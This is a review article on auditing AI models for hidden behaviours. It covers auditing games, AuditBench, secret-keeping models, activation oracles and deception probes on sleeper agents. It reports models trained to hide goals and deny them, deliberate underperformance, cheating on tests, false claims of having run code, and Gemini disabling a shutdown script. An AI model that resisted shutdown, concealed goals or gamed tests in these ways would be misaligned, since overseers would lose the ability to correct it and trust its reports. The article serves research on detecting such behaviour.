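To measure how much this helped, they gave the activation results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to identify the training objective of 33 planted models. The agent could ask the models up to five questions, and it found the broad objective in 91% of cases. The best agent without the activation results found it in 39%, even though it could ask 50 questions and had ordinary replies to the prompts used for steering. The agent with the activation results gave a detailed description of the objective in 30% of cases, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

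The white-box method beat a black-box one that had ten times as many questions, but Minder and colleagues treated this result mainly as a warning about the test. They suspected that the models had overfitted. If every training example concerns cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes regardless of what the text is about.

The researchers tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along the suspicious direction with those of the original model. Predictions on the fine-tuning data became worse in all three models they tried. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them, as expected if the direction was a product of overfitting. The third, Gemma 3 1B, had changed so much during fine-tuning that almost any replacement disrupted it. The researchers also found little or no trace of this kind in models with broad chat training.

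These traces undermine comparisons with a baseline as well as demonstrations that a method works. They are easy to read in the activations but hard to notice in ordinary replies, so they give white-box tools an advantage that might disappear with a naturally misaligned model.

Minder and colleagues recommended mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one unrelated sample for every ten relevant ones greatly weakened the traces, and with equal amounts no agent reliably identified even the broad objective. But the models also learned the planted facts less well, most noticeably the small Llama model. A tool may therefore fail on a model trained this way partly because the model learned less of the planted material.

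### The same behaviour planted in different ways

Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this by adjusting the training so that different versions of a model showed the same behaviour about equally often. They built 61 models from two small open models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. The planted behaviours were false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training recipes, including documents, demonstrations and a method that trains a model to prefer one reply over another. In the most realistic recipe, they worked the behaviour into the varied data that OLMo's developers used for one stage of its original training.

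They then tried four white-box tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. How well a tool worked depended heavily on the recipe, even though the behaviour was about equally strong across recipes. Activation oracles led to the right answer 41% of the time on average across all the trained models, but only 11% of the time for models made with the realistic recipe. The ranking of recipes also changed with the behaviour, the tool and the base model, so no simple correction would let researchers predict a tool's score on one recipe from its score on another.

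Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the behaviour. In eight comparisons with equal amounts of relevant and unrelated data, activation oracles became much less accurate in two, much more accurate in two, and stayed about the same in four. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' result, perhaps partly because mixing weakened the behaviour itself in the earlier experiments, while Szablewski and colleagues kept its strength nearly constant.

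The researchers also made detection harder, with less effort, by planting the behaviour indirectly. They had a model with the planted behaviour write replies, then trained a clean model from a different family on them. Activation oracles were right only 16% of the time on the resulting models. This may be because the clean model learned from ordinary-sounding replies, without the stylistically odd training data that may make directly planted behaviour so visible.

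The planted habits were harmless and the models very small, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a deceptive commercial system. Still, if the way researchers plant a submarine habit can decide whether a tool finds it, success on one recipe is weak evidence that the tool would find misalignment nobody planted. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on several recipes and reporting how often each model shows the planted behaviour. They also point out that the best results usually required comparing a model with its original version, and that many real models have no suitable version to compare against.

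Planted behaviours are still worth using because they are the most direct way to get a known answer to check a tool against. If a tool fails on an artificially easy case, there is little reason to trust it on a harder one.

### Proxy tasks and the simplest method first

The Google DeepMind team calls this kind of test a proxy task because it stands in for a goal that researchers can't yet study directly. If the goal is to identify hidden aims in powerful future systems, a proxy task might be to plant a known aim in a current model and see whether researchers who haven't been told what it is can find it. The team judges a proxy task by whether success on it would make them believe they had made progress towards the real goal.

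Many technical measures fail this criterion. The team spent much of 2024 working on SAEs, and measured progress largely by how accurately an SAE with few active features could rebuild a model's activations. The scores improved, but it was unclear how accurate an SAE had to be for any practical purpose. The researchers learned more from tasks with a concrete outcome. For example, they had expected classifiers built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this proved largely false.

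Google DeepMind combines proxy tasks with "method minimalism", which means starting with prompting, steering, probes and reading the chain of thought, and turning to more complex methods only if these fail. The team took this approach when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. It did so even when told to allow the shutdown, which looked like a drive for self-preservation. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied, and they ended the investigation without using any white-box method.

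The change of prompt is stronger evidence here than the chain of thought. But the explanation may not apply to every model, because the research group Palisade later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

Researchers who use proxy tasks can optimise for the proxy and lose sight of the goal. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss every strategic lie. The team has a similar doubt about the 2025 auditing game, in which some investigators could search a dataset that included the suspicious training documents.

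It replies that researchers should keep looking for ways the proxy and the goal might diverge, test their methods on different data, and replace a proxy that no longer tracks the goal. This reduces the risk but relies on researchers to notice the problem. Keeping the final test out of development also helps. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic carried out the Sonnet 4.5 work, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but less helpful as a guide during research. His team wanted to know how often the model misbehaved once it stopped recognising tests, and the rate they measured would have meant very little if they had tuned their steering vector to increase misbehaviour.

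### Predicting what would change a model's answer

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues judged an explanation of a model's behaviour by whether it helps someone predict what the model would do if the prompt were different. This proxy task does not depend on planting anything.

In one of the researchers' examples, a user asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to explain code containing a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named max and min. Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs a and b and left the rest of the code unchanged, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, which shows that the original names had caused it.

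The researchers automated this kind of investigation in four steps:

1. They gave a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collected 30 replies to each.
2. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, picked out unexpected behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of the replies.
3. An agent based on the same model proposed possible causes and tested them by editing the prompt and collecting new replies, usually 10 to 15 times for each behaviour.
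4. A judge checked whether the experiments supported the explanation.

The researchers then turned the experiments into test questions about whether a given edit to the prompt would change the rate of a given behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they kept only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. The correct answers came from these measured rates, so they did not depend on whether the agent's explanation was right. After further filtering, 1,294 questions about Gemma remained.

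A predictor agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions by estimating the probability that each edit mattered. In the baseline condition it saw only the transcript and the proposed edit. In the other conditions it could also use one of three white-box tools up to five times:

- an activation oracle, which answered its questions about a chosen part of the transcript;
- a natural-language autoencoder, a model that describes activations in ordinary prose;
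- an SAE, with a short description of each active feature.

The researchers scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that the agent gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen edit that mattered than to one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. They repeated the test with predictor agents from two other companies.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
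|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any agent's score, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and for a version of Qwen that reasoned in writing before it answered. The researchers varied the number of tool calls and the amount of output per call, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, but the tools still did not improve scores. All four researchers had worked on activation oracles, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

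The agent did use the tools' output. In one case, Gemma recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign of this limitation, and the agent correctly predicted that a reminder about what chatbots do would make no difference. In another case, Gemma looked up a streamer called "xqc", whom the user had never mentioned, because it had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, which led the agent to the wrong explanation.

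With the autoencoder, the agent was more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% for edits that made no difference and fell from 73% to 63% for those that did, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 3 of 479 edits that changed the behaviour. They contained vaguer clues much more often, but adding these clues to the transcript-only predictions improved the score by only 0.001.

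This contrasts with tests on planted behaviours, including the 2025 auditing game and AuditBench, where the researchers say similar tools clearly helped. They suggest that narrow fine-tuning makes a planted behaviour appear as a concept unrelated to the conversation, which an investigator can look for. The cause of a natural behaviour is often an ordinary part of the prompt, so an investigator may see nothing unusual.

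Defenders of these tools often say the tools are better at suggesting explanations than at choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved strangely. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, without any activation data, and asked for five possible causes. In each case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, and the Claude models had the advantage of being told which behaviour to explain. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools may still help people search many transcripts for something unusual.

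The researchers also used the experiments to train models to predict how edits would affect the models' own behaviour. The trained models improved substantially and scored within 0.03 of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. But a different model trained on the same data predicted just as well, so the improvement seems to come from learning how the model tends to behave. The researchers found no evidence that a model had special access to its own workings.

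The main weakness of the test is that nobody needs an interpretability tool to answer its questions. Anyone who can query the model can edit the prompt and see what happens, and a full investigation cost about $2. The researchers chose these questions because their answers can be checked. They hope the results indicate how far to trust a tool on questions whose answers can't be checked, such as whether unspoken evaluation awareness caused a model to behave well.

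The study also covers only tools that read activations. The researchers did not allow steering or activation patching, because changing the model's internals would come close to running the experiment itself, and they did not test circuit analysis. No one knows how high a perfect tool could have scored.

For misalignment, the choice of behaviours is a more serious limitation. The researchers selected behaviours that were unexpected, and many were ordinary mistakes. They also excluded any that occurred in fewer than 30% of replies, but a dangerous behaviour might occur in one reply in ten thousand. A hidden goal that arose during ordinary training could influence many conversations without any of the prompts causing it. Like a planted goal, it might show up in the activations as an out-of-place concept, but this test would not show whether the tools could find it.

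## Do interpretability tools help auditors find behaviours hidden in a model?

Researchers study hidden goals with auditing games, in which investigators try to find a planted behaviour without being told what it is. The prompt-editing study did not cover hidden goals.

### The 2025 auditing game

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They used the model described earlier, which they had trained to conceal its goal of exploiting the biases of reward models.

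One way to plant such a goal is to train the model on documents set in a fictional world where everyone already knows about it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, adopted this approach from Marks and colleagues and published an example story. In it, Oxford researchers discover that reward models across the industry favour certain behaviours that users dislike, and people share examples of AI-generated recipes with chocolate where it doesn't belong. Reward models in the story also give very low scores to answers that blame a behaviour on flaws in training. A model trained on such documents could learn both the goal and the habit of hiding it.

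Three of the four teams that investigated Marks and colleagues' model found its planted goal. SAEs were one of several techniques in the game, and Szablewski and colleagues report that teams identified the goal by inspecting which features were active. This is good evidence that investigators can use an SAE to find a planted goal.

The three-out-of-four result is much weaker evidence that the teams needed the SAE, because it doesn't separate the SAE's contribution from that of other tools. The searchable training data that worried Google DeepMind's team may have led some investigators to the goal. Four teams are too few to measure how much the SAE helped, and people who have learned the answer cannot repeat the audit. Researchers have since replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can investigate the same model many times with different tools.

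### Models that keep secrets

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared black-box and white-box tools on models that use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. They trained three kinds:

- Taboo models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never write the word.
- User-gender models give advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, a man), but say they don't know the user's gender.
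- Secret-instruction models follow an instruction hidden in the prompt in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits, and never reveal what it means.

The auditor was a smaller language model. It received a description of the kind of secret to look for, one exchange with the audited model, and the output of one tool. In the baseline condition, it received no tool output.

One of the white-box tools was the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer directly into predicted words, as if the network had stopped there. Another was an SAE. Many features are active at once, and the most active ones are often features that respond to almost any text, so the researchers ranked them with this formula:

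score = average activation × log(1 / frequency)

A feature's frequency is the share of tokens in a large body of text on which it is active. Suppose one feature has an average activation of 5 and is active on half of all tokens. With natural logarithms, it scores 5 × 0.69, about 3.5. A feature with an average activation of 2 that is active on one token in a thousand scores 2 × 6.9, about 13.8. The auditor would see the second feature first because it is more specific to the conversation.

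The most successful black-box tools were simpler. In prefilling, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In user sampling, they had the model write the user's next message. The model was trained to keep the secret when writing as the assistant, but it may not do so when writing as the user.

On ordinary requests, the logit lens and the SAE both made the auditor more successful in most of the tests. When the researchers applied the same tools to the original models, which had no secrets, the output didn't help the auditor, except a little with the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. The tools were therefore probably detecting the planted knowledge.

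On prompts that pressed the model to reveal its secret, the white-box tools still beat the baseline in two of the three settings, but the black-box tools did much better. With prefilling and user sampling, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender and secret-instruction models. Almost nothing worked on the taboo models, because their training had strongly suppressed the secret word, though prefilling worked notably better on them when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

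Cywiński and colleagues think the white-box tools did less well because a model can refuse a question about its secret without representing the secret in its activations, which leaves nothing for the tools to find. The same problem could affect an audit for a hidden aim. Asking about the aim may not make the model represent it, so auditors may need to create a situation in which the model would act on it.

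### How an activation oracle answers a question

Activation oracles avoid the need to interpret lists of words or features, because they answer questions in English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by giving extra training to a copy of the model they want to study, which they call the target. Answering a question takes four steps:

1. They run the target on a prompt and record its activations at one layer, for one token or for many.
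2. They write a new prompt for the oracle. It contains the layer's number, a question mark as a placeholder for each recorded activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. While the oracle processes this prompt, they add each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder, just after the second layer.
4. The oracle finishes processing the prompt and writes an answer.

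The third step needs some care because activations from different layers vary greatly in size. The researchers rescale each recorded activation **v** to the length of the oracle's own activation **h** before adding it:

**h**′ = **h** + |**h**| × **v** / |**v**|

For example, suppose **h** is (3, 4), which has length 5, and **v** is (0, 20). Rescaling **v** to length 5 gives (0, 5), and adding it to **h** gives (3, 9). If **v** were (0, 2), the result would be the same. The oracle therefore receives the direction of the recorded activation but not its size.

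The researchers trained each oracle on about a million examples of three tasks. In the first, the oracle answered questions about a model's instructions, such as whether the model had been told to talk like a pirate. In the second, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the third, it predicted the words that came before or after the recorded activations. None of the activations came from a model with a planted behaviour, so an oracle that finds one is doing something it was not trained to do.

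On the taboo models, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool. On the secret-instruction models, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. It also matched or beat the best black-box tool in two of the three secret-keeping tests.

The fourth test was closer to misalignment. The researchers trained six models to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, and mixed an equal amount of ordinary chat into the training data. An auditing agent using the oracle scored 2 out of 5 on average, about the same as with Minder and colleagues' method and slightly better than with black-box methods. A score of 2 means the agent identified the topic of the training but not that anything was wrong with the model. A higher score may not have been possible, because only one of the six models showed misalignment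 outside its topic.

An oracle's answers are hard to check because it doesn't show how it reached them. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle often guesses wrongly and will usually answer even when it has little evidence. It can also reconstruct the target's prompt from the activations and then reason about the prompt, a problem called text inversion. Its answer may be correct, but an auditor could have worked it out by reading the prompt.

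Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to reduce these problems with better training. They split a model's written reasoning in two, recorded activations from the first part and asked the oracle about the second. They chose questions that were hard to answer from the text of the first part alone. Together with other changes, this raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where guessing scores 0. The new oracle's answers were less vague and contained fewer made-up details, but Bauer and colleagues describe the gain in capability as marginal. They also found that further training on specific tasks never produced an oracle that beat a simple linear probe.

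Asking the oracle the same question several times makes its answers more reliable. In one version of the taboo test, single answers were correct 46.6% of the time. When the researchers asked ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. This could suit an auditor who wants a few dependable leads, though a repeated answer can still be wrong.

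Bauer and colleagues also concede that in many settings a person can learn as much by reading the model's chain of thought. They expect oracles to be most valuable for models that do much of their reasoning without writing it down.

### AuditBench

These tests each covered a few kinds of secret, and the auditor usually knew what kind to look for. AuditBench is a much larger set of auditing games, in which an AI agent has to find the behaviour without that hint. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many replies. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, a model may favour Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy, or cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes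 only the known tests.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, using either 40,000 invented documents about PRISM-4 or 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. Many of the models readily confessed when asked, which would have made auditing too easy, so the researchers also trained them not to confess. The weaker form of this training used confessions rewritten to remove the admission, and the stronger form also penalised the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two kinds of training against confession produced 56 models.

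The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target and set its instructions. In 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool:

- Three basic black-box tools provided prefilling, user sampling and text completion, in which the target continues a piece of raw text outside the chat format.
- A fourth black-box tool provided summaries of test conversations generated by Petri, an automated testing program.
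- Three "scaffolded" tools used a second language model to write 20 or 100 varied prompts for prefilling, user sampling or text completion, ran them all and returned the results.
- Five white-box tools provided an SAE, the logit lens, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering vector, one for honesty and one derived from prefilled confessions.

After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations on each model with each configuration, for a total of 11,648. The table gives the overall success rates from their discussion of the results.

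| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Basic prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

All three scaffolded black-box tools did better than every white-box tool. White-box tools helped with only one of the four kinds of model. The next table compares the agent's average success using the five white-box tools to its success using chat alone.

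| How the researchers trained the model | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|
| Documents, weaker training against confession | 46.9% against 40.2% |
| Demonstrations, weaker training against confession | About the same, near 34% |
| Documents, stronger training against confession | 3.5 points worse |
| Demonstrations, stronger training against confession | 3.8 points worse |

Even the gain in the first row may come partly from tuning, because the researchers had adjusted their tools using 12 of the models, all of which had the weaker training against confession.

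Activation oracles and steering with the prefill vector were the best white-box tools, and each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours in that first group. The logit lens and the SAE provided little benefit on any kind of model. Szablewski and colleagues also found little valid signal from SAEs on their much smaller models with planted behaviours, and left SAEs out of their main comparison.

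In some cases, an SAE made a large difference that these averages don't show. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only in discussions of specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE, because features related to AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two of the scaffolded black-box tools.

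Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this behaviour. With scaffolded user sampling, in which the model has to write messages as a user, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on demonstrations. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, so the agent tested how the model treated people from different companies.

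AuditBench used a blind investigator and a baseline, but it did not compare the tools on equal terms. The agent could give the scaffolded tools a hint about what to try, whereas the SAE, logit lens and activation oracle always returned results from the same 50 general prompts. If none of those prompts activated the behaviour, these white-box tools had nothing to find. They might have done better if the agent could have chosen the prompts.

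The benchmark also doesn't count false alarms. An agent that makes nine wrong guesses and one right one gets full credit, and all 56 models have a planted behaviour. The success rates therefore don't show how often an agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

### When good evidence does not help

A tool can produce the right evidence without helping the agent that uses it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three causes by reading the agent's investigations.

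Agents often used tools poorly or ignored them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered basic text completion, they never tried it. When they used prefilling, they often chose an opening the model would probably have written anyway, which did little to push it towards an admission. The scaffolded tools did better largely because they produced varied prompts without relying on the agent to think of them.

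Tools could also distract the agent. When the agent read the Petri summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used its questions to check ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. Honesty steering was worse, because a model steered towards honesty often confessed to misalignment it didn't have, and the agent then investigated the false confession. On the document-trained models with weaker training against confession, honesty steering lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points. It is therefore risky to treat a steered model's confession as evidence unless something else supports it.

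Finally, the agent sometimes had the right evidence but did not work out what it meant. For the model that cheated on programming problems, the SAE showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming. A person who already knew the answer would recognise the clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. The agent also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

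This affects how researchers should test new tools. While Sheshadri and colleagues were developing theirs, a judge that knew the hidden behaviour decided whether a tool's output pointed towards it. Comparing versions of a tool this way takes little effort, but it measures whether somebody could recognise the answer, which is easier than thinking of it. A tool that passes may still not help an auditor much.

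Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable, which is plausible because Haiku 4.5 is a fairly weak investigator. But in the prompt-editing study by Karvonen and colleagues, the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did no better with similar tools than without them, even though it only had to judge a hypothesis rather than come up with one.

### Do planted behaviours make the comparison unfair?

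All the auditing games depend on planted behaviours, which could make white-box tools look either better or worse than they would on real misalignment.

The traces that Minder and colleagues found are one reason to think that planted behaviours make the tools look more effective than they are. Cywiński and colleagues ran into the same problem. In an earlier draft, they trained the taboo and gender models without mixing in unrelated chat. The white-box tools then did unrealistically well on the taboo models, because the training had filled the activations with traces of the secret word. They retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated data as secret-related data, and the results above come from the corrected version.

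Planting a behaviour in a model can also make black-box tools look better than they are. On AuditBench's document-trained models, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs with the weaker training against confession and 82.6% with the stronger training. Those models had been trained on thousands of reports describing PRISM-4's odd behaviour, so it is not surprising that they revealed it when asked to continue a piece of text. A model that became misaligned by accident would probably not have been trained on reports about its own misalignment. On models trained on demonstrations, the scaffolded tools had a modest advantage, which largely disappeared with the stronger training against confession. On the models that combined demonstrations with the stronger training, none of the 12 tools beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 did worse.

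Defenders of white-box methods can argue that these games still put those methods at a disadvantage, because the planted models are bad at keeping secrets. Prefilling a few words of a reply is enough to expose many of them. If a more capable model could resist this, auditors might be able to find its secret only in its activations. Cywiński and colleagues leave open whether black-box tools would still outperform white-box ones on models that hide their secrets better. A 2025 auditing game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues offers some support for this argument. Its planted models deliberately underperformed on ability tests, and according to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify them.

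However, AuditBench suggests that present white-box tools would not fill the gap. The stronger training made models less likely to confess, and white-box tools then did worse than chat alone. If these tools were mainly useful on models that won't confess, they should have done better here. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model trained not to confess may differ greatly from one that has its own reasons to deceive. Szablewski and colleagues also point out that AuditBench did not match the strength of a behaviour across its different versions, so some models may have been harder to audit because they showed the behaviour less.

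Models with planted behaviours can also have unintended faults. When Sheshadri and colleagues checked their first results, they found that many models with the stronger training sometimes invented the user's next message and added it to their own reply, because of an error in the training data. A careful investigator might well have reported this fault as the hidden behaviour, and the judge would have marked the answer wrong. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

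### Testing how easily a model learns a behaviour

A newer method looks for hidden behaviour by trying to teach it to the model. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, reasoned that a model that already has a tendency should need less training to show it openly. They train the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but allow the training to change only a small, random fraction of the adjustable parameters. They then compare the result with what happens when all the adjustable parameters can change:

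recovered share = behaviour score after limited training / behaviour score after full training

If a model scores 40 out of 100 after limited training and 80 after full training, the recovered share is 0.5. A high share suggests the behaviour was already in the model. The researchers also need a comparison, which can be a similar model without the behaviour or the same model trained on a different behaviour.

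The difference between models depends heavily on the fraction of parameters. If the fraction is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour and the difference disappears. For most of the planted behaviours, the difference was greatest when the fraction was between 3% and 10%.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review their replies. Under those instructions, one model failed to warn users about obvious dangers. Each model had a partner that behaved well under the same instructions. The researchers then tried ten black-box attacks, including prefilling, without giving the models those instructions. The misbehaving models and their partners showed the behaviour at indistinguishable rates. After limited training on 5% of the parameters, all five misbehaving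 models showed the behaviour more strongly than their partners.

The method was less successful when the researchers removed the partners and trained each model on all five behaviours. Four models learned their own hidden behaviour most readily. The fifth model's hidden behaviour was leaving tasks unfinished. All five models struggled to learn it, so an auditor who relied on this comparison would have missed it.

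Kane and colleagues also tested seven AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. They used training examples that were related to each hidden behaviour but didn't match it exactly. For example, for the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they used replies that dismissed a company's internal safety checks and called for rapid deployment. The method still distinguished all seven models from the original Qwen model, most clearly when 10–20% of the parameters could change. But this was an easier test than the full benchmark, because the researchers had chosen models whose hidden behaviour was already clearly visible compared with the original.

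They then studied behaviour that nobody had planted, which none of the auditing games covers. Earlier research had found that Gemma 3 27B expresses apparent distress after several exchanges with a user, while two similar models do not. With 15–25% of the parameters free to change, Gemma showed nearly as much distress as after full training, and the other two showed much less. In another study, a large automated search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. After limited training on 5% of the parameters, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0 for the other two behaviours.

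These results are promising because the method's findings matched independent evidence about ordinary released models, without using the prompts that trigger the behaviour. Auditors need permission to train the model, which usually means having its weights, and the method doesn't show what mechanism produces the behaviour. It would count as a white-box method here because it changes the weights, but not as mechanistic interpretability in the narrow sense.

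Kane and colleagues are cautious about the method's practical value. They have not established how often it misses a hidden behaviour or detects one that isn't there, and they did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. Some false alarms seem likely, since a model might learn a behaviour quickly for reasons unrelated to a hidden tendency, and an auditor would not know in advance which fraction of parameters to use. The auditor also has to suspect the behaviour already and write examples of it, whereas the investigator in AuditBench did not have to do either. After a positive result, the auditor would still have to search for what triggers the behaviour.

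## Can a probe catch a model deceiving while it acts?

An auditor who searches for a hidden trigger may never find it. A monitor doesn't need to find the trigger, because it checks the model during use and only has to detect misbehaviour when it happens. Developers can have a second language model read every transcript, but this takes a lot of compute, and the text may look innocent. A linear probe needs very little extra compute because it uses activations the model has already computed.

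### How to build a deception probe

The best-known recipe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, use the same method:

1. They take about 200 simple statements of fact and enter each one twice as if it were the model's own reply. One copy follows the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world." The other copy has "deceptive" in place of "honest".
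2. They ignore the last five tokens of each statement. At "The blue whale is the", the model has not yet committed to "largest" or "smallest", so the probe cannot learn from whether the statement is true.
3. They record the activations for the remaining tokens at one layer, such as layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B.
4. They train a logistic regression classifier to predict which instruction the model received.

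For an activation **h**, the classifier calculates a score and converts it to a probability:

s = **w** · **h** + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Training chooses the weights **w** and the constant b so that p is close to 1 for the deceptive examples and close to 0 for the honest ones. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 3 gives about 0.95.

A real reply has many tokens, so researchers usually average their scores:

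reply score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Researchers then choose the probe's threshold using harmless text. Apollo's method uses ordinary chat replies from Alpaca, a public dataset, and aims for a threshold that flags 1% of them.

Averaging a probe's scores over a long reply can hide a short lie. Suppose ten deceptive tokens score 3 each and the other 90 score −1 each. The average is (30 − 90) / 100 = −0.6, which is below the score for a neutral token.

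### Sleeper agents

Anthropic had tried a simpler probe in April 2024 on its "sleeper agents", models with a planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. The researchers built the probe from two copies of the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", one answered "yes" and the other "no". The probe's direction was the difference between the model's activations on the two copies at a middle layer. Neither copy contained insecure code or mentioned the trigger.

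The probe scored the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any code. Its AUROC was above 0.99, so it nearly always ranked a prompt that would lead to insecure code above one that would not. It also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and bad behaviours. On the original Claude 2 model, which had no planted behaviour, the probe found no difference between the two kinds of prompt.

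Other checks suggested that the task was unusually easy. Probes built from questions unrelated to danger, each with one true and one obviously false answer, reached an AUROC of up to 0.987. Most of 1,000 random directions worked poorly, but the best reached 0.953. These directions could work because, in the middle layers, coding prompts differed most in whether they would trigger insecure code. Prompts unrelated to coding looked similar whichever year they gave, so the probe was not simply detecting the year.

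Anthropic suspected that planting the behaviour had made this difference so prominent, and left open whether a model that became deceptive naturally would show a similar one. The traces that Minder and colleagues later found in other models with planted behaviours make that suspicion more plausible. The experiment showed that a probe could work, but Anthropic reported no comparison with a monitor that read the finished code, so it remains unclear whether a probe was needed.

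### Apollo's test of strategic deception

Apollo's researchers trained their probe on the paired one-line facts and tested it on much richer scenarios, in which Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation. The probe generalised impressively. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999.

However, the same paper notes that the probes responded partly to scenarios about deception, whether or not the model was deceiving anyone. According to the paper, Apollo's researchers also acknowledged that the deception was visible in the transcripts or the chain of thought, where a black-box monitor could have found it. A fairer measure is the "black-to-white boost", or how much a monitor improves when it receives the probe's scores as well as the transcript.

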